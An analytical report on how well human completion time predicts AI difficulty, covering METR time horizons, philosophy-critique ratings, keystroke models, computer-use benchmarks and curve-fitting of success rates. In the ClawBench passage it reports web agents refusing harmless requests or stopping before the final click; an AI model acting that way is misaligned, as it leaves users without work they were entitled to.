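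In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments appear to come from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that METR also used to test Opus 5.5 in September. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each item pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of that text. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, such as whether its claims are correct and how much it weakens the position, and then give it an overall score.

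One text presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, so the critique fails, although it sounds clever. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

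An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short text and critique. In software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already do about 80% of 15-minute tasks in early 2025. If human time determined difficulty, the much stronger models in METR's 2026 update should have had little trouble with these ratings. The comparison is imperfect because rating worse than an expert is not the same as failing, and the experts' speed depends on years of studying philosophy. Still, the ratings are a good example of work that takes people little time but is hard for AI.

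The ratings also have a quality–time curve. In a test on 52 critiques, four to six people rated most of the critiques independently. Emery Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123 on a measure that combines the different scores, where zero means perfect agreement. After she checked her work, but before any discussion, the difference fell by more than a third, to 0.077. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.169, more than Cooper's first attempt, though the measure favours the people because the final average includes their own ratings.

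Extra time helped the models much less. Cooper and colleagues tested several of them with and without extended reasoning, measuring how often they ranked two critiques in the wrong order and giving more weight to clearer cases. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Their best guess is that extended reasoning helped little because companies train it mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. With these 2025 models, a larger time budget would have widened the gap in people's favour.

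Research can require the same kind of judgment. The reference page *METR* summarizes a test in which METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem and counted how many of five key insights it rediscovered. Mythos Preview found four, and Claude Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced research engineer would need an estimated several days to a week to find, test and implement the same insights. But Mythos Preview was poor at judging which ideas were good, did too little to test its hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions.

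Counting known insights gives research an endpoint, so human completion time can be measured. But the list of insights exists only because somebody has already done the research. A scientist working on a new problem doesn't know whether there are five insights to find or none, and has to decide when to stop looking.

### When the judges disagree

Even experts disagree about open-ended work, which limits how well anything can predict their ratings. The LMCA dataset has grown to 1,461 critiques. Epoch AI scores each model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. The dataset's creators estimate that the highest achievable correlation is about 0.85.

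If random disagreement accounts for that whole limit, 0.85² = 72% of the variation in the experts' ratings reflects the quality of the critiques, and the other 28% is noise. The same reasoning applies to any attempt to correlate human time with ratings of AI work:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliable share of the ratings) × √(reliable share of the times)

Suppose human time has a true correlation of −0.5 with the quality of a model's work, and experts rate that work as reliably as they rate LMCA's critiques. If human times were measured without error, the measured correlation would be −0.43. If each time came from a single attempt, and two thirds of the tasks took between half and twice the median time, only 44% of the variation in times would reflect real differences between tasks, and the measured correlation would fall to −0.28. Researchers should therefore expect a weak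 measured correlation on open-ended work even if the true correlation is fairly strong.

LMCA's raters had a detailed rubric and discussed their largest disagreements. Judges of logos or short stories may agree much less. If any two judges' scores correlated at 0.4, perfect predictions of logo quality would correlate at 0.63 with one judge's scores and 0.88 with the average of five judges' scores.

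Adding judges helps only to the extent that their disagreement is random. If they disagree because their tastes differ, their average score measures how widely people like a logo, while a real designer has to please one particular client. A logo that three judges love and two hate could get the same average as one that all five find dull.

Raters sometimes disagree because they lack a shared standard. Large differences among LMCA's raters often came from reading a text differently or disagreeing about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Discussion brought nearly all the differences to within 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, but the raters needed 7 to 8 hours of meetings for the 52 critiques. That is about nine minutes per critique for each person, roughly as long as it takes to rate a short one. Judging open-ended work reliably can therefore take about as much human time as the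 work itself.

### Budgets in hours

The best reason to keep measuring open-ended work in human time is that employers budget it in hours. A client who needs a logo can buy two days of a designer's time, but can't order a logo that will score 70 points. Before giving the job to a model, the client will want to know whether the result would be as good as what a designer would produce in two days. Human time is the right unit for that comparison, even if it is a poor measure of how hard the logo is to make. Hours also correlate fairly well with what clients pay, at least on the Remote Labor Index.

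AI companies also measure time horizons on their own messy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons from real work inside OpenAI and Google with those extrapolated from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in practice.

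Real work is messier than METR's tasks, but the gap may have other causes too. The extrapolations convert models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities into METR horizons instead of measuring performance on METR's tasks. The people whose times are counted may also differ in how well they know the project. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to fix the same problems in its software. If OpenAI and Google count the hours of employees who already know the project, their horizons would be much shorter than METR's even for identical work.

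## Can mechanical time be separated from thinking time?

Someone who types 40 words a minute needs an hour to copy 2,400 words of handwritten notes, and hardly has to decide anything. An editor might spend 55 minutes working out why a report's argument fails, then five minutes rewriting a paragraph. Both count as one-hour tasks, although they seem likely to differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. One proposal is to leave out mechanical time, which is spent typing, clicking, reading and copying, and count only thinking time, when the person is deciding what to do or looking for an idea.

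### Adding up keystrokes

Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published the keystroke-level model in 1980. It is a formula for predicting how long an experienced user will take over a routine computer task, so that designers can compare two programs before building either. MacKenzie (2003), in *Motor Behaviour Models for Human-Computer Interaction*, writes it as a simple sum:

execution time = t_K + t_P + t_H + t_D + t_M + t_R

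Each term is the total time spent on one kind of action. The standard times come from *The Keystroke-Level Model*, a chapter of Card, Moran and Newell's 1983 book.

| Symbol | Action | Standard time |
|---|---|---|
| K | Pressing a key or button | 0.2 seconds for an average skilled typist (range 0.08 to 1.2) |
| P | Pointing at something with the mouse | 1.1 seconds |
| H | Moving a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 seconds |
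| D | Drawing straight lines with the mouse | 0.9 seconds per line, plus 0.16 per centimetre |
| M | Preparing mentally for the next action | 1.35 seconds |
| R | Waiting for the computer | However long the user has to wait |

One of their examples is replacing a five-letter word in a document, using an early word processor called Bravo.

| Step | Actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reach for the mouse, point to the word and click | H + P + K | 1.7 |
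| Move the hand back to the keyboard | H | 0.4 |
| Think of the Replace command and press its key | M + K | 1.55 |
| Type the new word | 5K | 1.0 |
| Prepare to finish and press Escape | M + K | 1.55 |
| **Total** | 8K + P + 2H + 2M | **6.2** |

Thinking takes 2.7 of the 6.2 seconds, or 44%. In Poet, an editor that worked line by line, the same correction takes 15 keystrokes and four mental preparations. Thinking then takes 5.4 of the 8.4 seconds, twice as long as before, because of the software.

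In tests with 28 experienced users, the formula's typical error was 21% of the average predicted time. The researchers had told the users which method to follow, and they excluded about a third of the attempts because the users made mistakes or used a different method. The formula therefore predicts how long the work takes people who know what to do and do it correctly.

The Keystroke-Level Model also leaves out most of the thinking that matters in professional work. Card, Moran and Newell divide a task into acquisition, when the user works out what to do and how, and execution, when the user does it. The model's formula covers only execution. Acquisition took about two seconds when users read their instructions from a marked-up page. It takes 5 to 30 seconds per change in routine design work, where the user has to think of the change, and can take longer in creative writing. *Using the Keystroke-Level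 Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) limits M, the model's operator for mental activity, to routine acts such as remembering a file name, and excludes problem-solving and creative thought.

Even routine thinking time depends on practice as well as on the task. One user in the 1983 book made the same edit to the same sentence 1,100 times. The formula predicted 14.7 seconds of physical action and 9.4 seconds of thought, which was almost exactly right for her first error-free attempt. By attempt 527, her thinking time had fallen to about 3.3 seconds, although she still gave the same commands in the same order.

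Experience has a similar effect in Kieras's example of dragging a file to the trash. The hand movements take 3.5 seconds for everyone. A newcomer stops to find or check something at almost every step, which adds seven mental acts of about 1.2 seconds each, or 8.4 seconds. An experienced user needs only two, which take 2.4 seconds. The newcomer takes twice as long in total but spends 3.5 times as long thinking, so counting only thinking time would make the choice of person matter more.

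### Pauses and bursts of typing

Researchers who study writing separate mechanical time from thinking time by recording every keystroke. *Linguistic and Behavioral Alignment in Writing* (Vasylets and Marín, 2025) reviews this work. A pause is a gap between keystrokes longer than the writer needs to find the next key, and a burst is the stretch of typing between two interruptions. In an early study, adults writing in their first language produced about nine words per burst. Pauses can take up 60 or 70% of composing time.

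The length and position of a pause give some idea of what the writer is doing. Pauses are usually longest between paragraphs, shorter between sentences and shorter still between words. Pauses between sentences are related to planning the text as a whole, while pauses inside a word mostly reflect typing skill.

Most studies count a gap as a pause if it lasts at least two seconds, but researchers dispute that threshold. In the Bravo example, it would detect no thinking time, even though the task is 44% thinking according to the keystroke-level model. The longest gap, in which the user moves a hand, thinks of the command and presses the key, lasts 1.95 seconds. A shorter threshold would detect this thinking, but would also count slow typing as thinking.

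During a long pause, writers may be planning, but they may also be rereading, correcting something in their heads or looking out of the window. Asking them to think aloud doesn't solve the problem, because it can make them pause longer and more often. Recording their eye movements at least shows whether they are looking at the text.

Longer pauses also don't mean better or more demanding work. In *KLiCKe*, a large collection of keystroke logs, Tian et al. found that higher-scoring essays tended to have shorter pauses and a smaller share of deletions. Some of the thinking time in a log comes from a struggling writer rather than a demanding task, as with the slow readers in Goldhammer and colleagues' study.

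### Years of labour that AI can do

A formal proof is written as code so that a program can check every step. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had written a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original human-written proof is about 15,000 pages long. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Work on this scale would take people years of careful work.

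The short times partly reflect the number of agents. If 40 agents worked for all 24 days, they spent more than two and a half years in total. Their success is what matters for AI difficulty. The checking program helps a great deal, because an agent learns immediately that a step is wrong and can try again. This weakens the serial-steps argument.

In these projects, mathematicians had already found the main ideas, but writing the formal proofs still required a lot of thought. A published proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, and whoever formalizes it has to work out each one and choose how to express it. Axiom's project even exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A person doing this would spend most of the time thinking, so the proposal to count only thinking time would hardly shorten the measured time. The agents probably succeeded more because every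 step was checked than because the work required little thought.

### Seconds of work that AI gets wrong

Tasks on a graphical interface have the opposite problem. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 of them, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, emails and bank records. Two people timed each task. The benchmark counts a task as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the available points.

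| Human time | Share of tasks hard for agents | Number of tasks this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% | 4 of 9 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% | 35 of 61 |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% | 29 of 38 |

Longer tasks were more often hard for agents, but only one of the nine shortest was easy for them. With so few tasks, the true share of hard ones in that group could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. But full completion rates showed the same pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes.

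Comparison with the original OSWorld suggests that human time still predicts a good deal about model success. Tasks in the original take people about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a verified version of it. On the new benchmark, where the median task takes about 1.6 hours, the same model scores 20.6%. The log-odds of success fall by 3.0 over 5.6 doublings of human time, or about 0.53 per doubling, which is close to METR's slope in software. Some of the fall must have other causes, because the new tasks were also designed to be difficult in ways unrelated to length.

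The horizon differs more from the software results. A line through those two scores crosses 50% at about 17 minutes, whereas the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. An hour of work on a graphical interface seems much harder for these models than an hour of programming.

In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. According to standard times for pointing and clicking, a person can click its close button in 1.3 seconds. An agent looks at a screenshot, decides where to click, and misses because the advertisement has moved. If only thinking time counted, this step would add almost nothing to the task's measured length, even though it can stop the agent altogether.

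Such cases are uncommon, as only six of the 108 tasks have a screen that changes continuously. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that most agent failures come from problems other than basic control of the interface, such as forgetting instructions, missing messages that arrive during the task, and submitting work without checking it. Agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them. In one purchasing task, a chat message changes the rules while the agent is busy with an earlier request. A person might read that message in a few seconds, but an agent that ignores it will get the order wrong.

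*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests the short end of the completion-time range with 544 questions that are easy for people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text questions. The five best models still answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, so quick visual tasks are no longer hard for AI in general. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on slightly different versions of a question. The exam includes only questions that some model had already failed, so it is a poor sample of what people find easy.

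On live websites, the way an agent types can make it fail. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as booking appointments and applying for jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 33.3%. Some agents failed because websites identified them as bots, and their typing and mouse movements did not look human, though people produce such movements without thinking. Others refused harmless requests or stopped before the final click.

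Pointing also shows that human time can measure difficulty almost perfectly and still be of little use for AI. Under Fitts's law, the time needed to reach a target increases linearly with log₂(distance / width + 1), so small, distant buttons take longest. In an experiment described by MacKenzie, this relationship accounted for about 98% of the variation in pointing times with one device. But the difficulty comes from moving a hand. An agent that clicks by giving coordinates has no distance to cover, but it must find the right coordinates.

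### Counting only thinking time

To measure thinking time, researchers have to decide whether reading, searching and checking count as thinking. Suppose a lawyer spends an hour on a contract: 30 minutes reading it, 10 looking for related clauses, 10 deciding what to change, 5 typing comments and 5 checking them. If only deciding counts, the task contains 10 minutes of thinking. Kieras treats finding something on a screen and verifying an action as mental acts, which would raise the total to 25 minutes. Counting reading too, as most lawyers probably would, raises it to 55 minutes.

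The highest figure is 5.5 times the lowest, or about 2.5 doublings. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, that difference would move a predicted success rate from 50% to 81%. Defining reading as mechanical would also leave out the activity in which the purchasing agent failed.

Thinking and acting overlap as well. Experienced users look for an icon while moving their hand towards the mouse, and Vasylets and Marín cite evidence that fluent typists can plan and revise while they type. Subtracting mechanical time from the total therefore gives only the minimum thinking time. A 1,000-word report takes 25 minutes to type at 40 words a minute. If the writer needs two hours, the thinking time is between 95 minutes and two hours, which is precise enough to be useful. But a 5,000-word report takes 125 minutes to type at the same speed, so if the writer needs 130 minutes, the thinking time could be anything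 from 5 to 130 minutes.

Subtracting mechanical time from total time also magnifies the relative error. Suppose a task takes an hour, including 50 minutes of mechanical work, and each measurement is typically off by five minutes. The error in the total is about 8%, but the error in the remaining 10 minutes of thinking time is about seven minutes, or 70%. By the attenuation formula, errors this large could make thinking time look like a worse predictor than total time even if it were a better one.

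For many sets of tasks, removing mechanical time would hardly change the predictions anyway:

log₂(thinking time) = log₂(human time) + log₂(thinking share)

If thinking takes half of the time on every task, counting only thinking time halves every task's length and the horizon, and the predicted success rates stay the same. If the share varies between 40% and 80%, the correction can change the ratio between two tasks' lengths by at most a factor of two. The correction is therefore most useful for benchmarks that mix tasks that are nearly all copying with tasks that are nearly all thinking.

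### An experiment to decide it

Researchers could test the proposal by measuring both parts of the human time on the same tasks, running AI models on them, and fitting

log-odds of success = constant − a × log₂(mechanical time) − b × log₂(thinking time)

If a is close to zero, mechanical time can be ignored. If a and b are both clearly above zero, leaving out either part loses information. Adding a second variable almost always improves a model's match to the data used to fit it, so the model should also predict success better than total human time does on tasks that were not used in the fit.

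Kieras suggests a way to measure mechanical time without guessing at people's thoughts. When two programs demand very different kinds of thinking, he advises designers to imagine that the user already has the answers written on a yellow pad. An experimenter could provide a real pad, having one person do the task normally while another only enters the finished decisions. The second person's time would be mostly mechanical. Screen recordings and eye tracking could then help divide the rest of the first person's time into reading, searching, checking and deciding. Two annotators would label each recording so that their disagreement could be measured.

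Each agent should attempt the tasks twice, once with only the graphical interface and once with permission to write programs. If clicking and reading the screen cause failures, a should be larger when the agent has only the graphical interface.

The choice of tasks matters more than their number. Suppose mechanical and thinking time each have a standard deviation of two doublings, the model passes about half of the tasks, and each task supplies one result. If the logarithms of the two times correlate at 0.5, about 130 tasks would be enough to estimate a and b to within ±0.2. If they correlate at 0.9, because longer tasks tend to involve more of both, the same precision would require over 500 tasks. Researchers should therefore look for tasks that involve a lot of typing and little thought, and for tasks that involve a lot of thought and little typing.

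The recordings that Wang and colleagues made of people at work could supply part of the data. An AI model has already divided each recording into steps and named each step's purpose. The logs averaged 5,831 actions per person before the researchers merged consecutive keypresses and scrolls, and 981 afterwards, so the number of mechanical steps depends on how researchers count them. Wang and colleagues did not test whether mechanical or thinking time better predicts success. The recordings cover only 16 different tasks, so researchers could use them to estimate a and b only to within about ±0.6, even under the favourable assumptions above.

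FrontierMath separately estimates the hours needed to find a problem's key ideas and the hours needed to carry them out, but both figures are guesses rather than measured times. METR's suite, GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and OSWorld 2.0 each give a single human time per task, so none can yet show which part of that time makes a task hard for AI.

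## What does a weak relation do to a time horizon?

Researchers can calculate a time horizon from any success curve that falls even slightly as human time rises. But when the curve is nearly flat, the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate, and a small improvement in the model can lengthen it enormously.

The worker survey by Mertens and colleagues, in which people rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations, gives this curve:

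log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time in minutes)

At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so log₁₀ of the human time in minutes is 1.02 / 0.27 = 3.78, and the 50% horizon is about 100 hours. At an 80% success rate the log-odds are 1.386, so log₁₀ of the time is (1.02 − 1.386) / 0.27 = −1.36, and the 80% horizon is under 3 seconds. The table compares this curve with one that has the same 50% horizon and METR's typical software slope of 0.6 per doubling.

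| Success rate | Human time on the survey's curve | Human time with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6 seconds | 20 hours |
| 70% | 4.4 minutes | 38 hours |
| 60% | 3.1 hours | 63 hours |
| 50% | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 40% | 3,200 hours | 160 hours |

The survey's curve pools 41 models released between 2023 and 2025, so these figures illustrate the effect of a flat slope, not the horizon of any current model. Nearly all the survey's tasks take between 6 minutes and 5 days (120 hours). The 50% horizon is close to the top of that range, and the 80% horizon is far below the bottom, where the survey has no data.

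A flat curve also magnifies the effect of small errors on the horizon. If the workers had accepted five more answers in every hundred, the log-odds would have risen by about 0.2, and the 50% horizon would have been about 550 hours instead of 100. With METR's slope, the same change would have raised it to only 126 hours.

### Small gains and huge horizons

Now suppose a better model raises the survey's curve by 0.27 in log-odds at every task length. On a task where the old model succeeded 60% of the time, the new one succeeds 66% of the time. The 50% horizon, meanwhile, grows tenfold, from 100 hours to 1,000. With METR's slope it would grow from 100 hours to 137. In general,

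growth of the horizon = 2^(gain in log-odds / slope per doubling)

This explains how Mertens and colleagues can report that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 2.7 months, while failure rates take 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both figures come from one fit to the best models of each period:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023)

Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.308 × 0.301 = 0.093. Models gain 0.411 in log-odds a year, so they make up for a doubling in 0.093 / 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months.

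The failure rate depends on the yearly gain but not on the slope. When the log-odds rise by 0.411 a year, failures on a task fall at a yearly rate of about 0.411 times the success rate, so

years for failures to halve = 0.693 / (0.411 × success rate)

That gives 2.8 years at a success rate of 60% and 2.2 years at 75%. With the same yearly gain but METR's slope, the failure rate on such tasks would fall just as fast, but task length would take about 17 months to double.

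Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to a little over 70%. According to the same fit, the task length at which the best models succeeded 60% of the time rose from 90 minutes to about 70 hours.

### Comparing the pace of progress

Comparing doubling times is misleading when slopes differ. Mertens and colleagues place their doubling time of 2.7 months at the fast end of existing estimates. METR estimated that software horizons had doubled more slowly since 2023, every 131 days, or about 4.3 months. With a slope of 0.6, however, that rate means a gain of 1.67 in log-odds a year, four times the survey's 0.411. A year of progress would raise success from 50% to 84% on a software task and from 50% to 60% on a survey task. The factor of four is rough because the periods and the standards of success differ, but performance seems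 to have improved faster on software tasks despite their longer doubling time.

Doubling times can also mislead within the survey.

| Required quality | Time for task length to double | Time for failures to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Average worker | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| Superior | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

Mertens and colleagues write that progress is even faster at the higher standards. That is true of task length, but failures take longer to halve. This is partly because success rates are lower, so the same gain in log-odds removes a smaller share of the failures.

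Because a flat curve makes doubling times so short, they prefer to measure progress in success rates. If progress continues at the same pace, they expect success rates of 88–97% on most of the survey's tasks in 2030. The same fit puts the 50% horizon in January 2030 at over 100,000 years. The success-rate forecast may be wrong, but it describes something an employer could observe.

### Unequal steps in software

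A steep slope keeps a horizon from exploding, but measuring ability in hours also requires comparability, meaning that the same multiple of human time adds the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. METR's straight line in log-odds assumes this. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's software tasks by letting the line bend:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂ of the human time)

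Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can be steep in one place and flat in another, but it can never fall, and all the models share it. A second fit also lets each task be easier or harder than others with the same human time, and allows for the tendency of repeated runs to end the same way.

To compare the fits, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. On average, both of their fits were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the fits are nearly the same.

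The spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth on METR's chart in the years around GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, fell in this flat range.

Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for checking a horizon. The first plots each task's human time against its estimated AI difficulty and draws the spline through the points. A dashed line shows how steep the relation would be if human time accounted for half of the variation in difficulty. If the spline is at least that steep, human time has good predictiveness, meaning that it forecasts AI success well. If the spline is steep in some places and flat in others, comparability is poor.

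The second plot shows how success has changed across the models' release dates, with a separate line for each task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Widely spaced lines mean that human time predicts success, and uneven spacing means that multiplying the time matters more at some lengths than at others. On METR's tasks, the 4-minute and 15-minute lines run close together. The 15-minute and 16-hour lines would be 3.6 apart in log-odds with a constant slope of 0.6, but only 0.5 apart on the worker survey's pooled curve.

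### A chart of ability, labelled in hours

The fits also give each model an ability score that does not use hours. When Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted these scores to fit the scale of METR's chart, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match). The horizons they calculated from their own spline matched METR's less well.

The straight-line fit estimates a model's ability from its results on every task, from seconds to 30 hours, a range of 17 doublings. The flat stretch in the relation between time and difficulty covers only about four of those doublings, so it barely affects the estimated ability. It matters more when that ability is converted into hours. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR's fit may measure a general ability to do software tasks. They argue that if the relation between time and difficulty really bends, the result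 should not be called a time horizon, although it is still a useful measure.

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with less information. Its calculation used each model's overall accuracy, the task lengths and one fixed slope, but not which tasks each model had passed. It still produced the exponential trend, which shash42 suspects the logistic curve almost guarantees.

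A METR researcher replied that other curves also give an exponential trend. The researcher attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and overall scores rising at a roughly steady rate. If task lengths are spread evenly over 17 doublings, and success depends only on how a task's length compares with the horizon, each doubling of the horizon raises the overall score by about one seventeenth, or 6 percentage points. The change from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 was close to this. The horizon roughly doubled, and a commenter on the essay gives the overall scores as 70% and 75%.

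The researcher added that models consistently do worse on METR's longer tasks, which makes it reasonable to summarize their results with one horizon. A smooth trend in horizons can't establish that longer tasks are harder for models, because overall scores would produce a smooth trend even if task length made no difference.

### Which results survive a different curve

METR's software horizons change fairly little when analysts fit a different curve. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR tried 11 alternatives on the results of Claude Opus 4.6, including simple moving averages and curves with thicker tails. Reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. For recent models, most alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% one. When METR corrected for errors in the human times, the estimates moved closer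 together, and four curves gave 50% horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

The choice of tasks made a larger difference. Leaving out the tasks METR has published lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. For most other models, the horizon changed by only 5–10%. METR considers the selection of tasks the main source of uncertainty. Its confidence intervals allow for this, often by a factor of two in each direction, and most of the alternative results fall inside them.

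The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), an independent reanalysis using item response theory, found a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate. But it also found that steady and accelerating growth fit the past data equally well. Models would reach a 125-year horizon in mid-2032 with steady doubling, or at the end of 2029 with one form of accelerating growth.

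Horizons at 80% success are less certain. After allowing for large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Such differences can greatly shorten horizons at high success rates. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length. If difficulty among equally long tasks has a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, the model's 80% horizon on randomly chosen tasks is only about 4 minutes. Its 50% horizon is still two hours, because the unusually hard and unusually easy tasks balance out at that success rate.

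A statistician who works with METR agreed that an 80% horizon should be based on randomly chosen tasks, but their own analysis gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. One possible reason is that Moss included tasks with guessed human times, so errors in the guesses would look like real differences in difficulty. Until analysts resolve the discrepancy, an 80% horizon is a rough figure even in software.

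The worker survey gives much less stable results. Three curves that agree on the success rates at 30 minutes and 25 hours give different 80% horizons: 2.6 seconds for the logistic curve, 9 seconds for a straight line in percentage points, and 1.4 seconds for the half-life formula with a failure rate that declines during the task. Their 50% horizons are all between 92 and 106 hours, but only because the pooled curve crosses 50% near the tasks in the data. For August 2025, when the survey's newest models came out, the fit to the best models of each period gives a 50% horizon of about 1,400 hours. That is more than ten times as long as nearly every task in the survey, and no choice of curve can make up for the missing tasks.

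### Taking a horizon to another field

METR's January 2026 note reports that horizons were fairly similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Dividing the latest software horizon by 40 or 100 gives a correct horizon for visual computer use only if the two fields have the same slope and models improve equally fast in both. The table shows what happens when only the slope differs.

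| Slope per doubling | Where it applies | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Growth of the horizon when success on a task rises from 50% to 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | The steepest result on Project Euler's mathematics problems | 1/2 | 1.4 times |
| 0.6 | METR's software tasks | 1/5 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | METR's cutoff for using a horizon | 1/47 | 5.6 times |
| 0.08 | The worker survey | 1/140,000 | 200 times |

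When two fields have different slopes, the ratio between their horizons at 50% success differs from the ratio at 80%, and both ratios change as models improve. A difference in slope could explain Naam's finding that, at 80% success, horizons from real work at OpenAI were 33 times shorter than extrapolated METR horizons. If the two kinds of work had the same 50% horizon and METR's slope was 0.6, a slope of 0.19 in the real work would produce the whole gap. Comparing the horizons at 50% success would test this explanation, because a difference in slope could not be the cause if the gap were just as large there.

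Progress may also be slower outside software. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A software doubling time is therefore a poor forecast for such work, even if the slope for that work turns out to be the same.

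Researchers who want to report a useful horizon in a new field need to measure the slope there and include tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. Where the slope is as flat as in the worker survey, success rates at a few stated lengths are easier to interpret than a horizon, for example 65% on half-hour tasks and 54% on 25-hour ones. Nguyen and Fithian think a familiar unit would be especially valuable in robotics, where it could help the public follow progress, but they warn that the best unit may not be human time.

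## What could measure difficulty better?

Where human completion time predicts AI success poorly, researchers need another way to tell which tasks a model will fail. A good measure of difficulty would predict success on new tasks, be available before any model has tried them, and be understandable to people outside the field. Human time is available in advance and easy to understand, but it doesn't always predict success well. Several alternatives predict success well but are unavailable in advance, hard to understand, or both.

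### Difficulty worked out from models' results

Latent difficulty comes from the models' own successes and failures. Suppose three models each try the same three tasks many times.

| Task | Human time | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the formulas in a spreadsheet | 2 hours | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Lay out a slide | 30 minutes | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Transcribe a song | 20 minutes | 6% | 20% | 50% |

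The strong model's odds of success are 4 on the slide and 1 on the song. The middling model's odds fall from 1 to 1/4, and the weak model's from 1/4 to 1/16. Every model's odds fall by a factor of four, so the song is harder than the slide by the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The slide is harder than the spreadsheet by the same amount. The calculation doesn't use human completion time, which would rank these tasks in the opposite order.

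If a fourth model lays out the slide correctly 80% of the time, it is probably about as able as the strong model and should transcribe the song half the time. Real results are never this tidy, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results. Many fits also estimate each task's discrimination, which is how sharply success on it rises with ability.

*BRIDGE*, the method that Liu and colleagues use to predict human times, works even when most models have tried only some of the tasks. The original data covered 51% of all model-task pairs. When the researchers deleted 70% of those results and repeated the fit, the new difficulty estimates still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. This shows that the estimates are stable, but not that they would predict success on a new task.

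Latent difficulty is least informative for tasks that no model has tried or solved, and these matter most for forecasting. It can't be estimated for an untried task. If every model fails a task, the results give only a minimum difficulty, because they can't show whether the task is slightly or vastly too hard. Liu and colleagues therefore left out the cybersecurity tasks that none of their models had solved.

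One difficulty score per task may also not be enough. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, analysed the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions and allowed for several abilities. It found two main ones, general reasoning and safety. On a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, where refusing counts as the right response, models with stronger reasoning scored lower. A single difficulty scale would be misleading for such questions, since they get harder as a model's reasoning improves. Professional work could have a similar problem if, for example, one model is better at writing and another at slides.

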